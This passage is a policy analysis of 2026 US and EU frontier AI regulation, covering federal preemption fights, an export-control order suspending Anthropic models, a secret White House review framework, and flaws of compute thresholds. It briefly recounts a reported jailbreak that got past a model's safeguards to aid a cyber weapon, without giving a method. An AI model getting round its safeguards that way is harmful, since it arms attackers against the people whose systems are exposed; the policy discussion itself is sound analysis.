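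There is a reasonable case for this division. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so conflicting state rules on training would be hard to obey, whereas a hospital in Ohio can easily follow Ohio's rules on medical AI. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack. The case is weaker if the state laws barely conflict. Levi and colleagues called them an "emerging patchwork", but DWT found the three laws so similar that they had become a national standard in practice. Legislators told Dougherty (2026) that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, which few large developers could easily give up.

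Opponents' main objection is that Congress would replace working state laws with weaker federal ones. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft turned a minimum standard for state legislation into a federal maximum. ARI also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Broad preemption had already proved unpopular in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

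The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July. The narrower version would have stopped states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but let them keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still opposed the preemption and pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

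In September ARI and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for minimum federal rules that states could add to. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they also asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The breadth of the coalition suggests that support for development rules extends beyond a few specialists who fear extinction.

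Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. By December, none of the three leading frontier bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, had not formally joined the revision, though Trahan said the two were still talking. It isn't clear whether preemption divides them, but a national rule that replaces state laws is one of the few things supporters of regulation can offer to companies and legislators who would otherwise prefer no new law.

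Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses and sponsors have to start again. Thune and Cruz will no longer set the Senate's agenda. The new majority can schedule hearings and votes, but most legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. That makes the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor valuable, but the bill would need far more Republican support to become law.

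### Why strong rules stall

The costs of a training limit would fall mainly on the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted at the frontier. Each knows it would pay and has the money to fight it. The benefits would go to everyone spared an accident that might never have happened anyway, and people rarely organise around a disaster that didn't occur. Rules on use usually have identifiable victims, such as a tenant rejected by a screening program or a child harmed by a chatbot, and their families can testify before a committee. After the Hugging Face attack, development rules had an identifiable victim too, and the kill switch bill appeared within days.

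A bill that affects few companies can also be easier to pass, because legislators have few parties to satisfy. Texas's HB 1709 would have imposed paperwork on a vast number of ordinary employers, and legislators replaced it with a much lighter law in 2025. Illinois needed the consent of far fewer companies. Passage seems to depend on whether those companies will accept the rule, and they have accepted disclosure much more readily than a power to stop them.

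National rivalry also affects which development rules pass. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU's binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to keep young European AI companies from falling further behind. In the United States the rival is China. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, would not accept a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weak one to requiring developers to publish a safety plan or secure a model's parameters. Better protection against theft would also help the United States keep its lead.

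AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political committee, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues cite reporting by Irwin that AI spending in the 2028 election will far exceed what the industry spent in the midterms.

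It is hard to say how much this spending has changed. New York and Illinois both passed laws after Leading the Future began work, though neither is very strong. Spending can also have an effect that no one sees, if legislators decide not to introduce a bill after seeing what happened to Bores. The sudden increase in strong federal bills late in 2026 suggests that legislators' fear of the industry's money has limits, or that they now fear public opinion more.

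Companies have also asked for regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the fact that the largest were "clamoring for regulation" and wanted the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company.

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) described the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than existing law did. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that leaves it with most of the important decisions. Legislators should probably treat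 companies' requests for regulation as permission to act, but have someone else draft the bill.

Public opinion looks like less of an obstacle. Besides the surveys that Hendrix collected, Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by their own publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. But people can hold this view without voting on it, and a question about speed leaves out the treatments or income that a slower pace might postpone. Much of the most intense anger is about visible things, such as chatbots talking to children, job losses, or a data centre that uses local water and electricity. Opposition to data centres could slow development without any AI law, because companies need them to train models. But a county that refuses a permit doesn't distinguish a data centre that trains models from one that streams films, and the company may build elsewhere.

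Politicians in both parties seem to think that voters want some response. In essays for Transformer, Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards, and Moran argued that Republicans should offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Moran's approach would be compatible with a kill switch and reporting duties, but much harder to reconcile with a cap on training.

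### Strength predicts failure better than stage

Rules on development seem to have failed more because they were strong than because they applied to development. If the stage were the main obstacle, the state laws and the EU's Act should have been much harder to pass than they were. Many strong rules on deployment have struggled too. New York dropped its prohibition on dangerous releases. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions in 2024 and then postponed it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Newsom vetoed one that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, called mandatory transparency for frontier developers "the right starting point".

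This evidence favours strength as the better predictor, but there isn't much of it. California, New York and Illinois copied from one another, so their laws are closer to one success than three. Congress has not voted on the strongest federal bills, so they don't count as failures. The most important rejection was one governor's veto of a bill that both houses had passed.

Legislatures do pass strong rules on use when the rules are narrow. Illinois banned AI therapy, and the EU bans social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Banning AI therapy removes one service but leaves the model available for everything else. Far more people have a reason to object to a ban on training a frontier model, because it removes every service the model might have offered and the income from them. Legislators can't easily confine a training ban to the uses that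 worry them, so development rules are harder to pass mainly when they are far-reaching.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are meant to avoid this problem by limiting how long a restriction lasts. A company that must stop for 45 days loses much less than one that is never allowed to train a larger model, and the government has to justify each extension. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would be open-ended, so they will be a harder test of how much restraint legislators will vote for.

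## How the United States restricted AI models in 2026 without a new law

While Congress debated emergency powers, the executive branch was already using its existing powers to restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two newest models. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a public launch at officials' request. Both steps came within weeks of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement.

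### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, but did not offer it to the public. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the company gave selected companies and agencies access so they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The White House first considered a much stricter policy than the one it adopted. The Next Web reported that a draft executive order would have required a 90-day government review before release and given officials formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

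The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, relies on cooperation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may help select those partners.

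The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. That limit applies only to that section, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals, in America or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, had been available for only three days, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply,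 according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, The Next Web (2026) reported, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government did not publish the directive. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest account of its reasoning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. In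 his view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no safeguard in the industry could block every narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with such a flaw would halt nearly all new releases.

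Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, since neither the letter nor the full evidence is public. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem. But the administration's account doesn't explain why the directive, on its face, restricted only foreigners, when a dangerous jailbreak would be just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

Commerce eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter also let foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic use the model again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating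 wider access to Mythos 5, including for partners abroad.

### A request to OpenAI, and a secret framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. Instead, it released the model that day to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying it did so at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the change as "Bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

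The government issued no public order requiring any of this. The think tank argues that it didn't need to, because OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a rival's models and would have understood the risk of refusing. That is plausible, though a company might also agree to a short delay because it shared the government's worries about cyberattacks or wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer.

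The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August and went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would see the details. An unnamed White House official, quoted in Protect Democracy's filing, said that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order.

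Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended briefings. It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that could threaten national security, and not to open-weight models. A person familiar with one briefing told Fortune (2026) that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the government then review it, with no single agency in charge.

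In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the group's request for the records. On 30 October it withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that the government admitted to having. One is a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The system was therefore in use before the framework was finished and for weeks afterwards.

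The government's grounds for secrecy included national security, confidential commercial information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. Some of these grounds are reasonable. The lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and attackers might use a published cyber benchmark to choose which models to steal. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or whether a company can contest the result. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withholding in the documents it reviewed in early November, and the framework remained unpublished.

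### What export controls cover

Export controls govern the transfer of goods, software and technical information to other countries. The Commerce Department runs the main American system for items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Because information can leave a country without a shipment, the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export", and it means export controls could apply to sharing technology with a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

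Commerce normally consults the public before changing the rules, but it can skip that step by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thought Commerce had probably used one here, though the government never published its legal basis.

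Rozenshtein considered what Anthropic might have been exporting, starting with the model's parameters. These fit best because they are the technology itself, and a Biden-era rule briefly put them on the control list before the Trump administration withdrew the rule. But a customer who uses Fable over the internet never receives the parameters, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would have affected only the company's foreign staff (except permanent residents), possibly including people needed to fix the flaw.

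Fable's answers might instead have been the export. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such software might qualify. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

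The broadest possibility is that using the model from abroad was itself an export. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote access. It would have had little reason to do so if existing law clearly covered such use.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the power to send "is informed" letters as covering activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Earlier letters typically restricted sales to particular buyers, while this one apparently covered every foreigner in the world. A power concerned with nuclear or chemical weapons also does not obviously extend to a jailbreak that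 exposes software flaws.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it went beyond the export-control statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and said each day without the model threatened its survival. A ruling might have settled some of the legal questions, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide.

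### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also objects on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s it challenged the export restrictions on encryption software that Kapoor and Narayanan used as a warning, and helped establish that computer code is a form of speech. If the First Amendment protects publishing code, the government needs a strong justification and clear standards to require permission for sharing an AI model. EFF thinks export controls are especially easy to abuse when officials impose them unilaterally, but it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

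The encryption precedent fits some AI models better than others. Those cases concerned people who wanted to publish software for anyone to read and run, which is close to what a developer does when it releases a model's weights. Anthropic was selling access to a service and kept its code private. A court could treat that as ordinary commerce or decide that the model's answers are speech that customers have a right to receive. The free-speech objection would probably matter more for a rule against publishing open weights than it did for the June directive. It is weaker still against a rule on training, because a company that trains a model in private has not yet published anything, although a ban on training would also prevent later publication.

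EFF's other constitutional complaint is about the government's motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court suspended the resulting sanctions while the case continued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of spite, but the suspicion would have been much easier to dismiss if Commerce had applied a published standard to every company.

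### Two readings of the same month

People who think strong control is feasible can point to the June order, which took little effort. The government sent one letter, and within hours Anthropic, which disagreed with the order, had withdrawn a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* cites the research firm Gartner, which said no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using. Koonin seems right that a government can hold developers within its borders to account, and Anthropic's compliance weakens the idea that frontier companies are too powerful to regulate.

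Much of this depended on Anthropic running the models on servers it controlled, where it could switch them off. If it had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved very little after three days. The case provides only limited evidence that a government could restrict training. A government that can make a company switch off a product can probably make it stop a training run that officials know about. But compliance would be harder to verify, because almost nobody outside the company could tell whether a training run had stopped, whereas millions of customers could see that Fable was gone. Export law is also a poor basis for an order to stop training, because training a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing.

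The other reading starts with whom the order harmed. It was aimed at foreigners but also cut off American businesses and people using the models for defence. Cybersecurity experts protested in an open letter that the restrictions kept security teams from finding flaws before attackers did. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying on one supplier. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that also affected America's allies.

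These harms might have been justified to stop a real cyber weapon, but no procedure existed for determining whether there was one. There was no published test for Anthropic to pass, no independent body to weigh the evidence, and no date on which the restriction would lapse unless officials justified it again. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that harshly criticizes the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear rules. The FRONTIER Act is one attempt to create such a power, through short, reviewable orders.

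The second reading is more persuasive as a guide to what legislators should do, but it doesn't refute the first. The June order worked as an emergency stop. The administration lacked a fair way to decide when to impose or lift such an order, and a statute could supply one without making the power much slower to use.

Under either reading, the restrictions do little to limit development. Anthropic could keep training throughout June, and its American staff could keep using both models internally, though the ban on foreign employees must have disrupted some of that work. Chatham House pointed out that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development. The August framework may go a little further. Participants told reporters that during the 30-day review, a company's own employees would have only limited access to a covered model, in a secure environment that logged each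 use. That would limit internal deployment, but only if the company had agreed to take part, and only once the model was nearly ready to launch, after the company had had months to use earlier versions.

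## How development rules can miss their target

When a company begins a training run, officials can find out how many chips it has rented, how much data it has collected and roughly what it will spend, but not whether the finished model will be able to break into a hospital's network. A rule that applies this early has to rely on something measurable that tends to accompany danger, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute.

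A development rule can go wrong in four ways. It can let a dangerous model through or burden a harmless one. Companies can change their behaviour to avoid it without making anything safer. And it can stay in force after changes in the technology have made it outdated. Correcting one of these errors often makes another worse. For instance, raising a threshold exempts more harmless models but also lets more dangerous ones through.

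### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep improving training methods and data, so training a model of any given ability takes less computation each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C₀ operations today will take this many after t years:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Estimates of g have usually been about three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, collects several of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the requirement halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and a study by Gundlach and colleagues put the improvement at threefold.

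Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold. If training efficiency triples every year, another developer could reach the same ability with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. Both figures are far below California's threshold, and the second is also below the EU's.

Threefold a year is probably too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate for developers matching an ability that some model already has.

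| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Any one row is weak evidence on its own. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mainly because companies seldom disclose training compute and because models reach top scores on each benchmark too quickly for it to show a long trend.

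The faster rows probably also overstate what a very small developer could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to changes that help more at larger scale, and its own estimate is only about 2.1-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's description of its experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations but 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists with a single graphics card, but much less so about a company using 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the European threshold, because that is still an enormous training run.

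*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for the computing clusters they monitor, and that training would eventually move to clusters too small to monitor. Even MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations would stop excluding our example after about four years of threefold annual progress, or two years of tenfold annual progress, unless the treaty's limits on research slowed that progress. A threshold can still give people time to prepare. If two years passed between the first dangerous model and the first unregulated copy, they could fix a lot of software in that time.

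### Abilities that training compute does not measure

In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan use it to show that a count of training operations leaves out inference-time compute. The same model does better on many tasks when it has more of this compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini and its successors probably fell below even the European threshold.

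Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many times. Each answer then costs the user more, which would make a cheap chatbot unviable but would hardly deter someone who needs only one working attack on a bank.

Training compute still matters, but it no longer reliably indicates which models are more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its growth in the largest models at about fivefold a year, but also notes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and did better on a range of benchmarks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that governments liked the measure because very large pretraining runs need chips and electricity that officials can track, and because developers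 could roughly predict how good the result would be. When more of a model's ability comes from sources other than pretraining, the threshold becomes less accurate and officials lose some of their advance warning.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The imaginary 500-billion-parameter model described earlier took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Writing a trillion tokens with it, at two operations per parameter per token, would take 10²⁴ operations, and training a 50-billion-parameter model on that text would take another 3 × 10²³. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate the synthetic text but not to train the parent model, so the small model's total would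 be about an eighth of the European threshold. It would be worse than its parent at most things, but it might come quite close at whatever the developer chose the text to teach.

Companies acting in good faith would build small models anyway, because they are cheaper to run. But a threshold that brings expensive duties gives them another reason to stay below it, and officials who suspect this will have to audit what each company counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some questions such an audit would raise. If a model goes on learning after release, does its everyday use count as training? If a regulated model invents a more efficient architecture, does the law also cover a small model built that way? Two states might answer differently, and settling these questions would take experts' time without making any model safer.

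Counting one model's operations would not reveal some dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Either might be acceptable alone, but letting them work together creates a risk. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise a similar problem.

### Harmless models above the threshold

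By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The list includes GPT-4, but also a model from the oil company Saudi Aramco, OpenAI's video generator Sora, and Inflection-2, which dates from 2023. Hardly anyone would call these frontier models now. Epoch could not confidently place another 22 models above or below the threshold. When it had to infer training compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator without access to company records would face the same difficulty.

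The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. It forecasts 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 scenarios range from 61 to 528, so the later numbers are only a rough indication of scale.

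The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With 165 models, each staff member would have four or five to oversee. Companies will have retired many of those models by then, but someone still has to work out which ones need attention.

Critics of fixed thresholds want to move them in opposite directions. France and Germany pushed the EU to raise its threshold, partly to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *The Closing Window* argues for lowering thresholds as dangerous abilities get cheaper. Both can be right, because thresholds have two purposes and a single number can't serve both. A government that wants early warning of new abilities should watch the largest runs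 and raise its threshold as those runs grow, while one that wants to keep a known ability out of circulation should lower its threshold as the ability becomes easier to reproduce.

A relative threshold would serve the first purpose quite well. It might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in the largest run so far. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models to exceed that threshold in 2030, few enough for even a small agency to manage. But a dangerous model would no longer be regulated once the frontier moved far enough ahead, even though it would be no safer.

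### Who bears the cost of the errors

Mistral, a French company far smaller than Google, had two models on Epoch's list, one of them barely above the line at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that size has fewer people to spare for compliance, and Perault warned about this burden on small competitors. In October 2026 David Sacks made the same complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which would regulate models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks is a venture investor with an interest in start-ups, but the model counts support his point about how many the bill would cover.

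How much a badly drawn threshold favours large companies depends on what the law requires of developers above it. A small developer can write a safety plan, but having to wait for a training licence would harm it far more, even if the licensing board is fair, because established rivals can keep selling their models in the meantime. A high enough exemption favours small companies instead. California's full duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue, so a start-up that trains a very large model has fewer duties than Google. This protects competition, but the start-up's model can be just as dangerous.

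Open-weight developers face a different pressure, mostly from duties that assume they keep control of a model after release. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and as Ansari notes, anyone can fine-tune away the safeguards inside it. If the law made the original developer responsible for every later version, the prudent choice would be to stop publishing, which would hurt university researchers and small firms that adapt open models. Discouraging publication may be the goal for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but for other models it is a real drawback, and users may switch to open models from countries without the rule.

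A rule can also produce documents and little else. New York City's law on automated hiring tools leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, cites research on "null compliance" with this law, in which an employer publishes nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or ignoring it. Rules based on training compute could have the same problem if developers count their own compute and nobody else can see the chips.

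### What drug approval requires

People who propose licences for AI often have the Food and Drug Administration in mind. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the agency, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results, and they found that simply copying the FDA's model would suit frontier AI badly in several ways. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the risks may spread from one place to another, and many companies share the work of building and running a system.

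Drug approval works as well as it does partly because drugs are convenient to test. The product is a particular substance at a particular dose. The company says which disease it treats, so the agency knows which benefits and side effects to look for. The first trials usually involve only a few dozen volunteers, so an unexpectedly toxic drug harms few people, and they have agreed to take the risk. Patients later buy the same pills that were used in the trial.

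Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its developer may also change it within weeks of release, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan think banking is a closer comparison. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug company can rarely make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. An AI trial can also affect outsiders who never agreed to take part, as OpenAI's test did with Hugging Face.

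AI also lacks a method that companies and regulators both accept as showing whether a product is safe enough, as clinical trials do for drugs. Without one, a licensing board could require many tests and still not know what results should count as a pass.

Other parts of the drug system would transfer more easily. A government could require notice before a risky test and have the power to stop it, as the FDA can stop a drug trial. It could also collect reports of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such reporting for AI, but warn that doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. These measures help a regulator learn without requiring it to certify in advance that a model is safe.

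### Filters, mixed criteria and updates

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The EU's rule already works partly like this, since developers above the line can contest their classification. This mostly helps when the rule catches a harmless model, whose developer has every reason to ask for release from the heavier duties. The developer of a dangerous model below the line has little reason to come forward, so officials have to find it themselves. Caputo expects the European threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because a small office with too many models to consider needs a definite cutoff.

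Legislators could use several criteria together. The EU lets the Commission consider a model's benchmark results, number of parameters, energy use and business customers, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that measures are difficult to combine because officials learn them at different times.

| Measure | When officials can know it | Main weakness |
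|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Leaves out inference, and weakens as methods improve |
| The company's spending on AI | Before training | Misses small developers and cheap copies |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | During or after training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Comes too late for harm during development |

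A training licence can't depend on the measures closest to actual harm, such as how many people use a model or how it performs in tests, because these are available only after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous trait through testing brings a company under regulation, the company will have a reason not to look for it.

Regular updates would help with ageing thresholds. Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art, and it can do so without a new act of parliament. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on a change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,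 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

So a regulator with a clear duty and the necessary powers had left a threshold from 2023 in place for about three years. This may be partly justified, since companies plan large training runs well ahead and want to know which rules will apply. A government could skip thresholds and name the models it wants to restrict, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, but that gives developers no warning.

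### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead of sorting models. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, some feature of the company triggers the duties. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests.

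The main advantage of regulating companies instead of models is stability, because the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models do. A legislator with no technical training can also follow a company's spending. The law would apply to OpenAI whether its next advance came from pretraining, longer reasoning or many small agents. It would also cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, or managers quietly abolishing a safety oversight committee.

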